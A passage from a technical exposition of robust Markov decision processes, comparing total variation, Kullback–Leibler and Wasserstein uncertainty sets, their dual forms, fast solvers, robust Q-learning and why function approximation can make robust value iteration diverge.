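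One remedy is to forbid transitions to states that have zero nominal probability. Ho and colleagues did this in their experiments with partial policy iteration because the full ball can lead to overly conservative policies. The worst-case step then needs only the lowest value among the nominal next states. In the four-state example, A is still worth 7.2 because the worst state is already one of its possible outcomes. B rises to its nominal value of 8.1 because its transition is deterministic, and the restriction removes all uncertainty about any deterministic transition.

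Kullback–Leibler and chi-square sets have this restriction built in. Both measure departure through the ratio $p(s')/\bar p(s')$, and both divergences are infinite if nature gives positive probability to a state whose nominal probability is zero. Their dual forms therefore contain only nominal averages. For a Kullback–Leibler set of radius $\rho$, Huang and colleagues give the worst case as

$$\max_{\eta\ge0}\Big\{-\eta\log\mathbb{E}_{\bar p}\big[e^{-v/\eta}\big]-\eta\rho\Big\},$$

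which has no minimum over all states. (At $\eta=0$ the expression stands for its limit, the lowest value that the nominal distribution can reach.) This is convenient for computation, but it means that a transition missing from the data stays impossible at every radius. Such transitions are among the errors that a robust plan should cover, so a total variation set has a real advantage if the planner suspects that the nominal kernel has left something out.

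This advantage depends on how the distance is defined. Lu and colleagues note that earlier work on learning with total variation sets also defined the distance through a ratio, which implicitly ruled out new next states. They proved the dual form without that condition. Two papers can use the same name and radius for different sets, even when they agree on the factor of two.

### What a fail state assumes

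If rewards are non-negative and there is a fail state, the lowest value is zero and the worst-case step becomes

$$\max_{\tau\ge0}\Big\{\mathbb{E}_{\bar p}\big[\min(v,\tau)\big]-\rho\,\tau\Big\}.$$

A planner can estimate this from nominal samples alone. Value iteration also converges at rate $\gamma(1-\rho)$ instead of $\gamma$. With $\gamma=0.99$, $\rho=0.1$ and rewards between 0 and 1, reaching an error of 0.01 takes 60 sweeps instead of 917.

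Lu and colleagues need only a weaker condition, which they call vanishing minimal value. It requires the optimal robust value to be zero in some state, which need not be absorbing. They note that the condition suits tasks with sparse rewards. An absorbing emergency state satisfies it in their inventory problem.

The fail state is a strong assumption because nature can send the process there from every state with probability $\rho$ at each step, whatever the planner does. This may fit a walking robot that can fall at any moment, but it does not fit many other systems, and a planner who adds an artificial fail state for convenience can get a badly misleading value. For example, a process that earns 0.5 at every step whatever happens has a robust value of 50 at $\gamma=0.99$. With an artificial fail state and $\rho=0.1$, the computed value is 4.6.

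Negative rewards cause a related problem. Adding a constant to every reward can make them all non-negative, but the fail state's reward must still be zero after the shift. In the original units, the fail state therefore gives the lowest possible reward forever.

A known minimum, or any lower bound on it, can replace $\min v$ in the same way. The result is still a valid guarantee, but it loosens as the bound drops further below the true minimum. In the example above, a bound of zero gives 4.6 again.

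Often the planner doesn't need the minimum to choose a policy. Suppose the radius is the same everywhere and rewards depend only on the current state and action. Let $M_{s,a}$ be the mean of the worst $1-\rho$ share of next-state values, and let $U$ solve

$$U(s)=\max_a\big\{r(s,a)+\gamma(1-\rho)\,M_{s,a}(U)\big\}.$$

Adding a constant to every value adds the same constant to $M_{s,a}$, so the substitution that worked for contamination works here too. The optimal robust value is

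$$V(s)=U(s)+\frac{\gamma\rho}{1-\gamma}\,\min_x U(x),$$

and the same actions are optimal for both. An artificial fail state therefore changes the values by a constant but leaves the policy alone. As with contamination, the minimum matters again if the radius varies between actions.

The function $U$ is itself a robust value. The mean of the worst $1-\rho$ share is the lowest expected value over all distributions that raise no next state's probability by more than a factor of $1/(1-\rho)$, and none of these distributions puts probability outside the nominal support. Lu and colleagues use this link to extend their results to sets that limit the probability ratio directly. Even when the planner can avoid searching for a minimum, it still doesn't know what to do in states it has never sampled, which can make learning from the nominal system alone impossible.

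### Fast exact updates on finite sets

A general linear programming solver can find the worst case of an L1 set, but its maximum running time grows roughly as $S^{4.5}$. Ho and colleagues compared their tracing method with the commercial solver Gurobi over 200 sweeps of value iteration. For an inventory problem with 500 states and a separate radius for each state-action pair, Gurobi took 583 seconds and the tracing method took 0.36 seconds. The gap was smaller for a 4,000-state problem of balancing a pole on a cart, which has only two actions and few possible next states per action. Gurobi took 23.4 seconds and the tracing method took 1.9 seconds.

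The method also covers weighted L1 sets, which multiply the change in each state $i$'s probability by a weight $w_i$ when measuring distance. Moving a unit of probability from $i$ to $j$ then lowers the expected value by $v(i)-v(j)$ and uses $w_i+w_j$ of the radius, so nature starts with the move that lowers the value most per unit of radius. Suppose that in the four-state example the state worth 0 has weight 5 and the others have weight 1. Moving probability from the state worth 10 to the state worth 0 lowers the expected value by $10/6\approx1.7$ per unit of radius, but moving it to the state worth 6 lowers it by $4/2=2$, so nature makes the second move first. As the radius grows, the state that receives probability can change, and a state can give up probability more than once. On the 500-state inventory problem, the weighted version took 20.7 seconds, compared with 440 for Gurobi.

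A modeller can use the weights to penalize shifting probability to implausible states. But each weight belongs to a single state rather than a pair of states, so the penalty for shifting probability to a given state cannot depend on how far it moves.

In the s-rectangular version, nature has a single budget for each state and divides it among the actions. Suppose nature can move 0.1 of probability in total over actions A and B. Lowering A's expected value to $u$ requires moving $(8.2-u)/10$, and lowering B's to $u$ requires $(8.1-u)/8.1$. Nature lowers both to the same $u$, because if one action were better, the planner could take it and the budget spent on the other would be wasted. The two amounts add up to 0.1 at $u=7.70$. The planner can guarantee this value by taking A with probability 0.45 and B with probability 0.55. It could guarantee only 7.29 if nature had a separate budget of 0.1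 for each action.

Ho and colleagues find $u$ by bisection. They guess a value, add up the budgets that the actions require, and raise the guess if the total exceeds the available budget or lower it if the total falls short. On the 500-state inventory problem, this took 19.7 seconds, compared with 1,716 for Gurobi.

Their partial policy iteration reduces the number of these updates. It evaluates each policy only approximately and tightens the tolerance each round. This matters because some natural shortcuts in robust policy iteration can cycle forever. Partial policy iteration provably converges at least as fast as value iteration, at rate $\gamma$. On a weighted inventory problem with 1,000 states and a separate radius for each pair, it took 6.9 seconds, compared with 394 seconds for robust value iteration, when both used the fast updates.

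The algorithms in Ho and colleagues' 2026 paper compute the smallest change to the nominal distribution that lowers the expected value to a given target, instead of tracing the whole curve of worst-case values. For a weighted L1 set, this means maximising a piecewise linear function of one variable with at most $2S-2$ pieces. With $A$ actions per state, a full sweep takes on the order of $AS^2\log S$ operations, compared with $AS^3\log S$ for the tracing method and $AS^2$ for an ordinary MDP. The approach also works for Kullback–Leibler and other curved sets, where the tracing method does not apply.

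On random problems with 100 states, 100 actions and an unweighted L1 set, robust value iteration took 104 seconds with the new updates and 4,241 with the tracing method. The commercial solvers CPLEX and Gurobi took 16,941 and 32,160 seconds. But the tracing method was faster on all 15 standard benchmark problems, including a taxi-routing task that took 31 seconds with tracing and 560 with the new updates. A likely reason is that actions in the benchmarks lead to only a few next states, which leaves a short curve to trace, whereas each action in the random problems could lead to 30% of all states. The tracing method may therefore still be the better choice for sparse problems.

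## What does a Wasserstein set assume, and when can its worst case be computed?

A Wasserstein set limits the average distance over which nature moves probability. Write $d(z,y)$ for the distance between states $z$ and $y$. A transport plan $\Pi$ lists how much probability nature moves from each nominal next state $z$ to each state $y$, including what it leaves in place. The rows of the plan must add up to the nominal distribution $\bar p$ and its columns to nature's distribution $p$. The Wasserstein distance is the cost of the cheapest plan,

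$$W(\bar p,p)=\min_{\Pi}\sum_{z,y}\Pi(z,y)\,d(z,y),$$

and the uncertainty set at a state-action pair contains every $p$ with $W(\bar p,p)\le\rho$.

In the four-state example, the next states lie at positions 0, 1, 2 and −1 and are worth 10, 6, 0 and 8.1. Let $d$ be the distance between positions and let $\rho=0.1$. Under action A, nature gets the largest drop per unit of distance by moving probability from position 1 to position 2, which loses 6 over a distance of 1. Moving it from 0 to 2 loses 10 over a distance of 2, which is 5 per unit. Nature therefore moves 0.1 of probability from position 1 to position 2, and A's value falls from 8.2 to 7.6. Action B leads to position −1, three units from the worst state at position 2, so nature can move only 0.033 of probability to that state. B's value falls from 8.1 to 7.83, so the planner chooses B.

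### The distance is a modelling choice

Suppose a model predicts that a robot will stop at exactly 2 metres, but it stops a small distance $\varepsilon$ further on. The predicted and true distributions are both point masses, meaning that each puts all its probability on one state. The total variation distance between them is 1 however small $\varepsilon$ is, because they give the event "stops at exactly 2 metres" probabilities of 1 and 0. Their Wasserstein distance is $\varepsilon$. To cover an error of one centimetre, a total variation set must therefore have radius 1, which makes it contain every distribution, while a Wasserstein set needs a radius of only 0.01 metres. Wasserstein sets are therefore a natural choice for small physical errors, such as a slightly wrong friction coefficient or a sensor with a constant offset.

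A Wasserstein set also gives the planner a reason to keep away from danger, which a contamination set does not. Suppose every position in a field is worth 10 and everything beyond a cliff edge is worth 0. With $\rho=0.1$ metres, the worst-case probability that a robot goes over the edge is 0.2 if its nominal next position is half a metre from the edge, but only 0.02 if it is five metres away. The worst-case values are therefore 8 and 9.8. Under contamination or total variation with a radius of 0.1, both positions are worth 9.

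Wasserstein sets are poorly suited to rare large errors. If a fault sends a drone 100 metres off course with probability 0.01, the Wasserstein distance from the fault-free prediction is 1 metre. A set of that radius covers the fault, but it also lets nature displace the drone by 1 metre on every step. A total variation set covers the same fault with a radius of 0.01.

All of this depends on the distance $d$, which the modeller has to choose. If the state consists of a position and a speed, the ordinary Euclidean distance treats an error of one metre as equal to an error of one metre per second. It also treats two points on opposite sides of a thin wall as close, though they may be far apart along any path the robot could take. The modeller can rule out some errors altogether by setting their distance to infinity. Neufeld and Sester (2022), in *Robust Q-learning Algorithm for Markov Decision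 Processes under Wasserstein Uncertainty*, do this for states that record the last few values of a time series. Only the newest value is uncertain, so they set the distance to infinity for any change to the older ones.

### Equal radii do not mean equal protection

The radius of a Wasserstein set is a length, unlike that of a contamination or total variation set, which is a probability. If we change the units of position in the four-state example from metres to centimetres, a radius of 0.1 allows only a hundredth as much movement. A is then worth 8.194 and B 8.097, so the planner chooses A again. As Huang and colleagues point out, equal radii of different sets need not describe comparable errors.

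How the Wasserstein set compares with the total variation set of the same radius depends on the distances between states. If all distinct states are exactly 1 apart, the Wasserstein distance depends only on how much probability moves, not where it goes, and the two sets are identical. If states are at least 1 apart, as in the four-state example, the Wasserstein set lies inside the total variation set, so its worst-case values of 7.6 and 7.83 are higher than the total variation values of 7.2 and 7.29. If some states are less than 1 apart, the Wasserstein set may not lie inside the total variation set, as the example of the two point masses shows.

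The order of the distance also matters. A Wasserstein distance of order 2 averages the squared distance and takes the square root, which gives long moves much more weight. With a radius of 0.1, nature can move probability by an average squared distance of at most 0.01, so A is worth 8.14 and B 8.09. Some papers limit the average squared distance itself. Zhong and Ye do this, so their limit of 0.01 corresponds to a radius of 0.1 in papers that take the square root.

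### A cap on slopes

The dual form follows from the general recipe of letting nature pay a price $\eta$ per unit of departure, with a refund of $\eta\rho$. Here the departure is the cost of a transport plan, so nature minimises

$$\sum_{z,y}\Pi(z,y)\,\big(V(y)+\eta\,d(z,y)\big)-\eta\rho.$$

Nothing now links the different nominal next states. From each $z$, nature sends all the probability to the state $y$ with the smallest total of value and transport cost. Maximising over the price gives

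$$\min_{p:\,W(\bar p,p)\le\rho}\mathbb{E}_p[V]=\max_{\eta\ge0}\Big\{\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\bar p}\Big[\min_{y}\big(V(y)+\eta\,d(z,y)\big)\Big]-\eta\rho\Big\}.$$

Huang and colleagues state this for continuous values between 0 and $B$ on a cube, and show that the best $\eta$ is at most $B/\rho$. For any larger $\eta$, the subtracted term $\eta\rho$ exceeds $B$, so the bound is negative and useless, since the values are never below 0.

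As a function of $z$, the inner minimum is the highest function that never exceeds $V$ and has no slope steeper than $\eta$. This formula therefore caps the slopes of the next-state values at $\eta$, while the total variation formula caps the values themselves at a threshold $\tau$. For action A, the best cap is 6, the steepest slope in the example. It leaves every value unchanged and gives $8.2-6\times0.1=7.6$. A cap of 5 lowers the value at position 1 from 6 to 5 and gives only 7.5. The best $\eta$ is also the rate at which the worst case falls as the radius grows.

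The search over $\eta$ is easy because the function is concave in a single variable. The search over $y$ is difficult because it must be repeated for every nominal next state and every trial value of $\eta$, whereas the total variation formula needs only one minimum, $\min V$, for the whole state space. With 100 sampled next states and 20 trial values of $\eta$, one state-action pair requires 2,000 searches over all states. In a continuous state space, each of these searches can be as hard as finding $\min V$.

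A poor choice of $\eta$ still gives a valid lower bound on the worst case, but a search that misses the best $y$ makes the result too high. Suppose the planner evaluates action B and overlooks position 2. The best move it finds is to position 1, so it computes a worst case of 7.995 instead of 7.83, and the policy may not achieve 7.995. The search for $y$ can be limited to states within $(V(z)-\min V)/\eta$ of $z$, because the best $y$ is never further away. When $\eta$ is small, this range can cover the whole state space.

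### Exact methods on a finite set

With $S$ states, the worst-case step is the linear program described above, which has $S^2$ transport variables. Zhong and Ye allow any rational distances between states.

A greedy method can replace the general LP solver. For each nominal next state $z$, the planner plots every state's value against its distance from $z$. The lower edge of the points' convex hull gives the lowest average value nature can reach from $z$ at each average distance. For position 0 in the example, this edge runs straight from value 10 at distance 0 to value 0 at distance 2. Position 1 lies above the line, so nature never moves probability there from position 0. The planner then combines the segments from all of an action's nominal next states, weights their lengths by probability, and uses the radius on the steepest segments first. For action A, the worst-case value falls at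 rate 6 until $\rho=0.2$ and then at rate 5 until it reaches zero at $\rho=1.6$.

If rewards depend only on the current state and action, these curves are the same for every state-action pair, so the planner computes them once per sweep of value iteration. For 1,000 states, it computes 1,000 curves with 1,000 points each, which takes fewer operations than the ten million multiplications of an ordinary sweep with ten actions per state. For a million states, it computes $10^{12}$ points per sweep. The planner also needs to sort the states by distance from each $z$, but only once, because the distances do not change.

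### Wasserstein balls around several estimated kernels

Some papers call a set "Wasserstein" even though it ignores the distance between states. *Fast Bellman Updates for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust MDPs* (Yu, Dai and colleagues, 2023) starts from $N$ estimates of the transition probabilities, which might come from separate data sets. It treats the kernel itself as random, and its uncertainty set contains every distribution over kernels within Wasserstein distance $\theta$ of the $N$ estimates. The distance between two kernels is the L1, L2 or L∞ distance between their lists of transition probabilities, so moving probability to a neighbouring state counts as much as moving it to a remote one.

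The expected return at one step is linear in the transition probabilities, so only the average kernel matters. In effect, nature shifts each estimate, with a limit on the average size of the shifts, and the process follows the mean of the shifted estimates. With a single estimate, the set is an ordinary L1, L2 or L∞ ball. With L1, the set is a ball around the average estimate for any number of estimates, because nature can produce any allowed change to the mean by taking the same fraction of a state's probability from every estimate. The L1 version with radius $\theta$ is therefore the s-rectangular total variation set of radius $\theta/2$ around the average estimate.

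Grand-Clément and Kroer (2021), in *First-order Methods for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust MDP*, had computed the updates for such sets by taking many cheap gradient-like steps instead of solving each optimisation problem exactly. The number of operations per update grows with the number of states and the number of actions, each to the power 2.5, and rises quickly as the tolerance shrinks. Yu and colleagues instead split the problem for the L1 and L2 distances:

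1. Guess the worst-case value of the state. For each action, find the smallest shift that brings its expected value down to the guess. If the shifts for all the actions together exceed the budget, raise the guess, and otherwise lower it.
2. To find the smallest shift for one action, put a price on expected value and search for the right price. At a fixed price, the $N$ estimates separate into $N$ independent problems.
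3. Solve each of these by sorting the states (for L1) or by projecting a vector onto the set of probability distributions (for L2).

The L∞ version needs neither search, because its limit applies to each estimate and action separately. In all three cases, the amount of computation grows linearly with the number of actions and with $N$, and only slightly faster than linearly with the number of states.

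The table gives the time in seconds for a full run of value iteration on random problems with a discount factor of 0.8. In each problem, the numbers of states, actions and estimates are equal.

| Distance between kernels | Number of states | Yu and colleagues | Gurobi | First-order method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 30 | 116 | 1,968 | over 4,000 |
| L2 | 70 | 12,388 | 22,097 | over 10,000 |
| L∞ | 40 | 0.32 | 11.6 | 3,934 |

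The speedups are large for L1 and L∞ but less than twofold for L2. With 50 states, the L2 method took about as long as the commercial solver Gurobi. These problems are tiny, and the results don't show how long the computation would take for a set based on distances between states.

### Q-learning with distances between states

Neufeld and Sester do use distances between states. Their states form a finite set of points in $d$-dimensional space, and they adapt Q-learning to the dual form. After taking action $a$ in state $s$ and arriving in $s'$, the learner updates its table by

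$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow(1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a)+\alpha\Big(\min_y\big\{r(s,a,y)+\gamma\max_bQ(y,b)+\eta\,\|s'-y\|\big\}-\eta\rho\Big).$$

Here $\eta$ is the value of the dual variable that maximises the dual form for the current table and the nominal distribution at $(s,a)$. Neufeld and Sester proved that the table converges to the optimal robust values with probability 1 under the usual conditions on step sizes, provided the learner keeps visiting every state-action pair.

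Unlike Wang and Zou's method for contamination, this one requires the nominal distribution, because a single transition does not determine $\eta$. If the learner chose the best $\eta$ separately for each observed state, its average for action A would be 7.73 instead of 7.6, because nature would have a fixed budget for each outcome and could not shift it to the outcomes where it does the most damage. Each update also searches all the states, both to find $\eta$ and to apply it.

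Neufeld and Sester tested the algorithm on a betting game. The state is the number of heads in ten coin tosses, and the player can bet that the next ten will give more heads, bet on fewer, or sit out. A correct bet wins a dollar, and a wrong bet or a tie loses one. The nominal model is a fair coin. The Wasserstein distance between the distributions of heads in ten tosses for a fair coin and for a coin that lands heads with probability $p$ is $10\,|p-0.5|$, so a radius of 1 includes every coin with $p$ from 0.4 to 0.6.

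The ordinary policy bets in every state except five heads. With a radius of 0.5, the player bets only after two or fewer heads, or eight or more, and with a radius of 2, the player never bets. Over 100,000 rounds with different coins, the policies earned the following amounts in dollars.

| True probability of heads | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary policy | 35,082 | 22,892 | −1,567 | −18,438 |
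| Radius 0.5 | 9,920 | 13,323 | 16,491 | 4,554 |
| Radius 1 | 2,050 | 4,387 | 11,091 | 15,201 |
| Radius 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The robust policies do much better than the ordinary policy when the coin is badly biased. But for biases of 0.4 and 0.5, which the radius-1 set covers, the ordinary policy earns the most. The policies with radii of 0.5 and 1 do better than the ordinary policy only for coins outside their sets. With the set that covers a bias of 0.3, the player sits out every round.

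The sets are this conservative because they contain much worse distributions than those of biased coins. After three heads, a bet on more heads has an expected immediate reward of 0.66 with a fair coin. With a radius of 0.5, nature can lower this to −0.05 by turning every result of four heads, and some results of five, into three, which changes wins into ties. A biased coin would also change the probabilities of the other results.

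### When the worst case is a penalty on slope

If the value function is smooth, the search over $y$ may be unnecessary. Suppose $V$ is $L$-Lipschitz, which means that $|V(y)-V(z)|\le L\,d(z,y)$ for all states. For any transport plan within the radius,

$$\mathbb{E}_p[V]=\sum_{z,y}\Pi(z,y)\,V(y)\ge\sum_{z,y}\Pi(z,y)\,\big(V(z)-L\,d(z,y)\big)\ge\mathbb{E}_{\bar p}[V]-L\rho.$$

The worst case is therefore at least the nominal average minus $L\rho$. The bound is exact if nature can use the whole radius on moves that lower $V$ at the full rate $L$. In the four-state example $L=6$, and the bound is exact for action A up to a radius of 0.2. For action B the bound is 7.5, below the true worst case of 7.83, because moving from position −1 lowers $V$ by at most 2.7 per unit of distance.

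The bound can also lead a planner to choose the wrong action. In this example, it subtracts 0.6 from the values of both actions, so the planner prefers A, although B has the better worst case. A single constant $L$ lowers every action's value equally, so a planner who uses it at every step gets the ordinary policy with a lower value estimate. To affect the policy, the penalty has to depend on the slope of $V$ near the next states each action leads to.

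For a small radius and a smooth $V$, the order of the distance determines which slope counts. With order 1, nature spends the whole radius on the steepest average drop available from any possible next state. With order 2, it spreads small shifts over all the next states, and the loss is approximately

$$\rho\,\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\bar p}\big[\|\nabla V\|^2\big]}.$$

Suppose an action leads to a flat region with probability 0.99 and to a slope of 100 with probability 0.01. The order-1 penalty is $100\rho$ and the order-2 penalty is $10\rho$. Such penalties are attractive for deep reinforcement learning because computing a gradient at sampled next states takes far less work than searching the state space. But a gradient contains only local information. Half a metre from the cliff edge, the gradient is zero because the field is flat, although the worst case at $\rho=0.1$ is 8 instead of 10.

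The Lipschitz bound extends from one step to the whole horizon. Assume that the reward is $L_r$-Lipschitz in the state, action and next state, and that changing the state or action by a distance $h$ changes the next-state distribution by at most $L_P h$ in Wasserstein distance. If $\gamma L_P<1$, the ordinary value function is Lipschitz with constant

$$L=L_r\Big(1+\frac{(1+\gamma)L_P}{1-\gamma L_P}\Big).$$

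Each step can then lose at most $(L_r+\gamma L)\rho$, and summing over the horizon gives a total loss of at most

$$\frac{(1+\gamma)\,L_r\,\rho}{(1-\gamma)(1-\gamma L_P)}.$$

Neufeld and Sester (2024), in *Bounding the Difference Between the Values of Robust and Non-Robust Markov Decision Problems*, proved this bound on the gap between the optimal ordinary and robust values when the nominal kernel is the true one. The bound doubles if the true kernel is elsewhere in the set. It is linear in the radius and does not depend on the number of dimensions, although the radius needed to cover estimation error may well depend on it. But the bound is sensitive to $L_P$. With $\gamma=0.9$ and $L_r=1$, it is $190\rho$ for $L_P=1$ and $1{,}900\rho$ for $L_P=1.1$, and there is no bound for $L_P$ above 1.11.

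### A positive radius limits the slope

The condition $\gamma L_P<1$ fails for many ordinary systems, and the value function can then be infinitely steep even if the rewards and dynamics are Lipschitz. Wang and Blanchet (2026) give a simple example in *Lipschitz Regularity in Wasserstein Robust Stochastic Optimal Control*. The state $x$ lies between 0 and 1, there is one action, and the next state is the smaller of $2x$ and 1. The discount factor is $\gamma=1/\sqrt2\approx0.71$. The reward is zero up to $x=1/2$ and $\sqrt x-1/\sqrt2$ above it.

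The value function is $V(x)=\sqrt x$. For $x\le1/2$, this holds because the reward is zero and $\gamma\sqrt{2x}=\sqrt x$. The slope of $\sqrt x$ is 5 at $x=0.01$, 50 at $x=0.0001$, and unbounded as $x$ approaches zero. The distance between two starting points near zero doubles at every step. Discounting multiplies its effect by 0.71 per step, which is too little to offset the doubling, so the effect of a small initial difference grows until the process leaves the region near zero.

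A Wasserstein set removes the steep part of the value function. If $2x\le\rho$, nature can move the next state to 0, where the process stays and earns nothing. With $\rho=0.1$, every starting point up to 0.05 has a robust value of zero.

Wang and Blanchet proved that, for any positive radius, Lipschitz rewards and dynamics give a Lipschitz robust value function, whatever the size of $\gamma L_P$. Their argument compares two states $x$ and $x'$ a distance $h$ apart.

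1. The nominal next-state distributions at $x$ and $x'$ differ by at most $L_P h$. By the triangle inequality, the set of radius $\rho$ at $x$ lies inside the set of radius $\rho+L_P h$ at $x'$.
2. The worst case falls with the radius at a rate equal to the best $\eta$. This rate is at most $H/\rho$, where $H$ is the largest possible expected value of the reward plus the discounted next-state value. Enlarging the radius at $x'$ by $L_P h$ therefore costs at most $L_P hH/\rho$.
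3. The worst case at $x$ is thus at most this much lower than the one at $x'$, apart from the difference in rewards. The same holds with $x$ and $x'$ exchanged, and taking the best action in each state preserves the bound.

For order 1 and rewards between 0 and 1, $H$ is at most $1/(1-\gamma)$. If the reward is $L_r$-Lipschitz in the current state, the robust value function is Lipschitz with constant at most

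$$L_r+\frac{L_P}{(1-\gamma)\,\rho}.$$

This bound does not include the slope of the next-state values, so errors no longer compound from step to step. In the square-root example, $H$ is at most 1, and the constant is about 21 for $\rho=0.1$ and 201 for $\rho=0.01$. Wang and Blanchet also cover higher orders and unbounded state spaces, where they require non-negative rewards and a limit on how fast rewards and states grow.

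Other sets do not have this effect. The next state in the example is deterministic, so a Kullback–Leibler set contains only the nominal distribution and the value function remains $\sqrt x$. Contamination and total variation sets with radius 0.1 reduce the discount factor to 0.64, so the robust value grows roughly like $x^{0.65}$ near zero, which is still infinitely steep at $x=0$.

A finite slope makes the value function easier to approximate, because the values at grid points then bound the values between them. But the guaranteed constant can be very large. With $\gamma=0.99$, $L_P=1$ and $\rho=0.01$ it is about 10,000, and a grid would need a spacing of about 0.00002 to keep the value at every point within 0.1 of the value at the nearest grid point. The constant doesn't give a useful penalty either. Multiplying it by $\rho$ gives at least $L_P/(1-\gamma)$, which for $L_P\ge1$ is at least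 as large as the highest possible value, so the planner still has to measure the actual slope of $V$.

### Perturbing the next state or the noise

In many models, the next state is $f(s,a,w)$, where $w$ is random noise such as customer demand or a gust of wind. The planner can then put the Wasserstein ball around the distribution of $w$ instead of around the distribution of the next state.

The two sets coincide if the noise is added to the state. If the model multiplies the noise by a factor $\sigma(s,a)$ before adding it, a noise radius of $\rho$ becomes a next-state radius of $\rho\,\sigma(s,a)$, so nature has more freedom where the system is more volatile. In other models, the distributions that nature can produce may not form a ball in any distance. In the inventory problem, a ball around the distribution of the next stock level can include distributions that give impossible stock levels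 positive probability, which a ball around the distribution of demand excludes.

A ball around the noise is more realistic, but nature can no longer correct for errors in $f$ itself. The square-root example has no noise, so the ball changes nothing and the value function stays infinitely steep. To obtain a Lipschitz value function in the noise version, Wang and Blanchet require that a change in the noise can offset a difference in state. One sufficient condition is that for any two states a distance $h$ apart and any noise $w$ in one of them, some noise within $L_P h$ of $w$ leads to the same next state from the other. Additive noise that can take any value meets this condition if the rest of the dynamics is Lipschitz.

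In the noise version, it also matters whether nature sees the current action before choosing the noise distribution. If it does, a deterministic policy is enough. Otherwise, the planner may gain by randomising, as with s-rectangular sets. Wang and Blanchet prove the Lipschitz result for both cases, but the sufficient condition is stricter when nature does not see the action, because the same substitute noise must work for every action.

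## Why does approximating the value function break robust dynamic programming?

When there are too many states to store each one's value in a table, the planner can represent the values by a neural network or, as Wang and Zou did for R-contamination, by a weighted sum of features such as position and speed, $V_w(s)=\phi(s)^\top w$. Changing one weight then changes the values of many states, and usually no choice of weights reproduces a robust Bellman update exactly.

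The planner therefore adds a fitting step. For a fixed policy $\pi$, it computes robust Bellman updates at the states in its data and picks the weights that come closest to them on average:

$$w_{k+1}=\arg\min_w\sum_s d(s)\,\big(V_w(s)-(T^\pi V_{w_k})(s)\big)^2.$$

Here $d(s)$ is the share of the data that comes from state $s$. The fit is a projection $\Pi$ onto the set of functions that the features can represent, so each round applies $\Pi T^\pi$ instead of $T^\pi$. The projection can make the iteration diverge, even if the planner solves every worst-case step exactly.

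### Two norms that do not match

The robust Bellman operator shrinks the largest error across states, but it can increase the average error $\|x\|_d=\sqrt{\sum_s d(s)\,x(s)^2}$. The projection never increases the average error, but it can increase the largest one. In *Robust Markov Decision Processes on Continuous State Spaces*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) give this mismatch as the reason that standard methods such as temporal-difference learning can diverge in robust problems.

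A two-state example shows how this happens. State 1 has feature 1 and state 2 has feature 2, so their approximate values are $w$ and $2w$. All rewards are zero, so the true values are zero and $w=0$ represents them exactly. From either state, the nominal kernel leads to state 1 with probability 0.9 and to state 2 with probability 0.1, and the two states appear in the data in the same proportions. The discount factor is $\gamma=0.99$, and the uncertainty set is a total variation ball of radius 0.2.

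Suppose the planner starts from $w=-1$, so the values are −1 and −2. Nature raises the probability of state 2 to 0.3, and the update in both states is $0.99\times(-0.7-0.6)=-1.287$. The best fit to these two numbers is

$$w=-1.287\times\frac{0.9\times1+0.1\times2}{0.9\times1^2+0.1\times2^2}=-1.089.$$

| | At the start | After the robust Bellman update | After the fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest error | 2.00 | 1.29 | 2.18 |
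| Average error | 1.14 | 1.29 | 1.24 |

Neither step increases the error in its own norm, but both errors are larger at the end of the round than at the start. Every later round multiplies $w$ by 1.089 again, so after 100 rounds it is about −5,000. A reward of −0.01 in both states is enough to start the same growth from $w=0$.

Under the nominal kernel alone, each round multiplies $w$ by 0.92 and the iteration converges. Each state appears in the data as often as the kernel visits it in the long run, so states that matter more in the updates also get more weight in the fit. Nature, however, sends the process to state 2 in 30% of transitions, while only 10% of the data come from there, so the fit mostly matches state 1 and extrapolates to state 2. The same difficulty arises in off-policy reinforcement learning, where the data come from a different policy than the one being evaluated. Roy,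 Xu and Pokutta (2017) point out in *Reinforcement Learning under Model Mismatch* that robust methods are always off-policy in this sense, because the worst kernel differs from the one that generates the data.

### The density-ratio condition

Tamar, Mannor and Xu (2014), in *Scaling Up Robust MDPs using Function Approximation*, gave a condition that rules out divergence. For some $\beta<1$, every distribution $p$ in the uncertainty set must satisfy

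$$\gamma\,p(s')\le\beta\,\bar p(s')\quad\text{for every next state } s'.$$

So no next state's probability may exceed its nominal value by a factor of $1/\gamma$ or more. To see why this is enough, take two value functions $u$ and $v$ and let $p$ be the worst distribution for $u$. As in the earlier contraction argument,

$$(T^\pi v)(s)-(T^\pi u)(s)\le\gamma\sum_{s'}p(s')\,\big(v(s')-u(s')\big)\le\beta\sum_{s'}\bar p(s')\,\big|v(s')-u(s')\big|.$$

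The last sum is an average under the nominal kernel. If $d$ is that kernel's long-run distribution, taking this average cannot increase the average error. The robust Bellman operator therefore shrinks the average error by the factor $\beta$, and the projection doesn't undo this. The iteration converges, and its average error is at most $1/(1-\beta)$ times that of the best possible fit. If the data come from another policy, $\bar p$ must be the kernel under that policy, so the condition also limits how far the two policies can differ.

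With $\gamma=0.99$, the limit on the ratio is 1.0101, so the probability of a next state can rise from a nominal 0.1 to at most 0.101. The largest set that respects this limit lets nature discard the best 1% of outcomes, which lowers the value of action A in the four-state example from 8.2 to 8.18. A planner who wants more protection must either give up the guarantee or shorten the horizon by using a smaller $\gamma$.

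Total variation and Wasserstein balls generally violate the condition at any positive radius, because they let nature move probability outside the nominal support, where the ratio is infinite. Restricting nature to the nominal support doesn't solve the problem. In *Natural Actor-Critic for Robust Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proved that for any f-divergence (a family that includes Kullback–Leibler and chi-square) and any positive radius, some nominal kernel makes the set violate the condition. This is because multiplying a tiny probability uses very little of the radius. For example, a chi-square radius of 0.01 lets nature double any probability below 0.0099.

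The condition is sufficient but far from necessary. In the two-state example it limits the total variation radius to about 0.001, but the iteration converges up to a radius of 0.094. Tamar and colleagues also tested their method on option trading with $\gamma=0.98$ and a set that severely violated the condition. They had no convergence problems in any experiment and concluded that the condition is not a serious limitation in practice. But an option expires after a fixed number of steps, which limits how long errors can compound, so I would not assume the same holds for infinite-horizon problems.

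The condition doesn't apply to transitions into a terminal state, whose value is known to be zero. An earlier version of the work, Tamar, Xu and Mannor (2013), *Scaling Up Robust MDPs by Reinforcement Learning*, reports that other states can't be exempted by storing their values exactly, because the iteration may diverge even if the only violation is at one such state.

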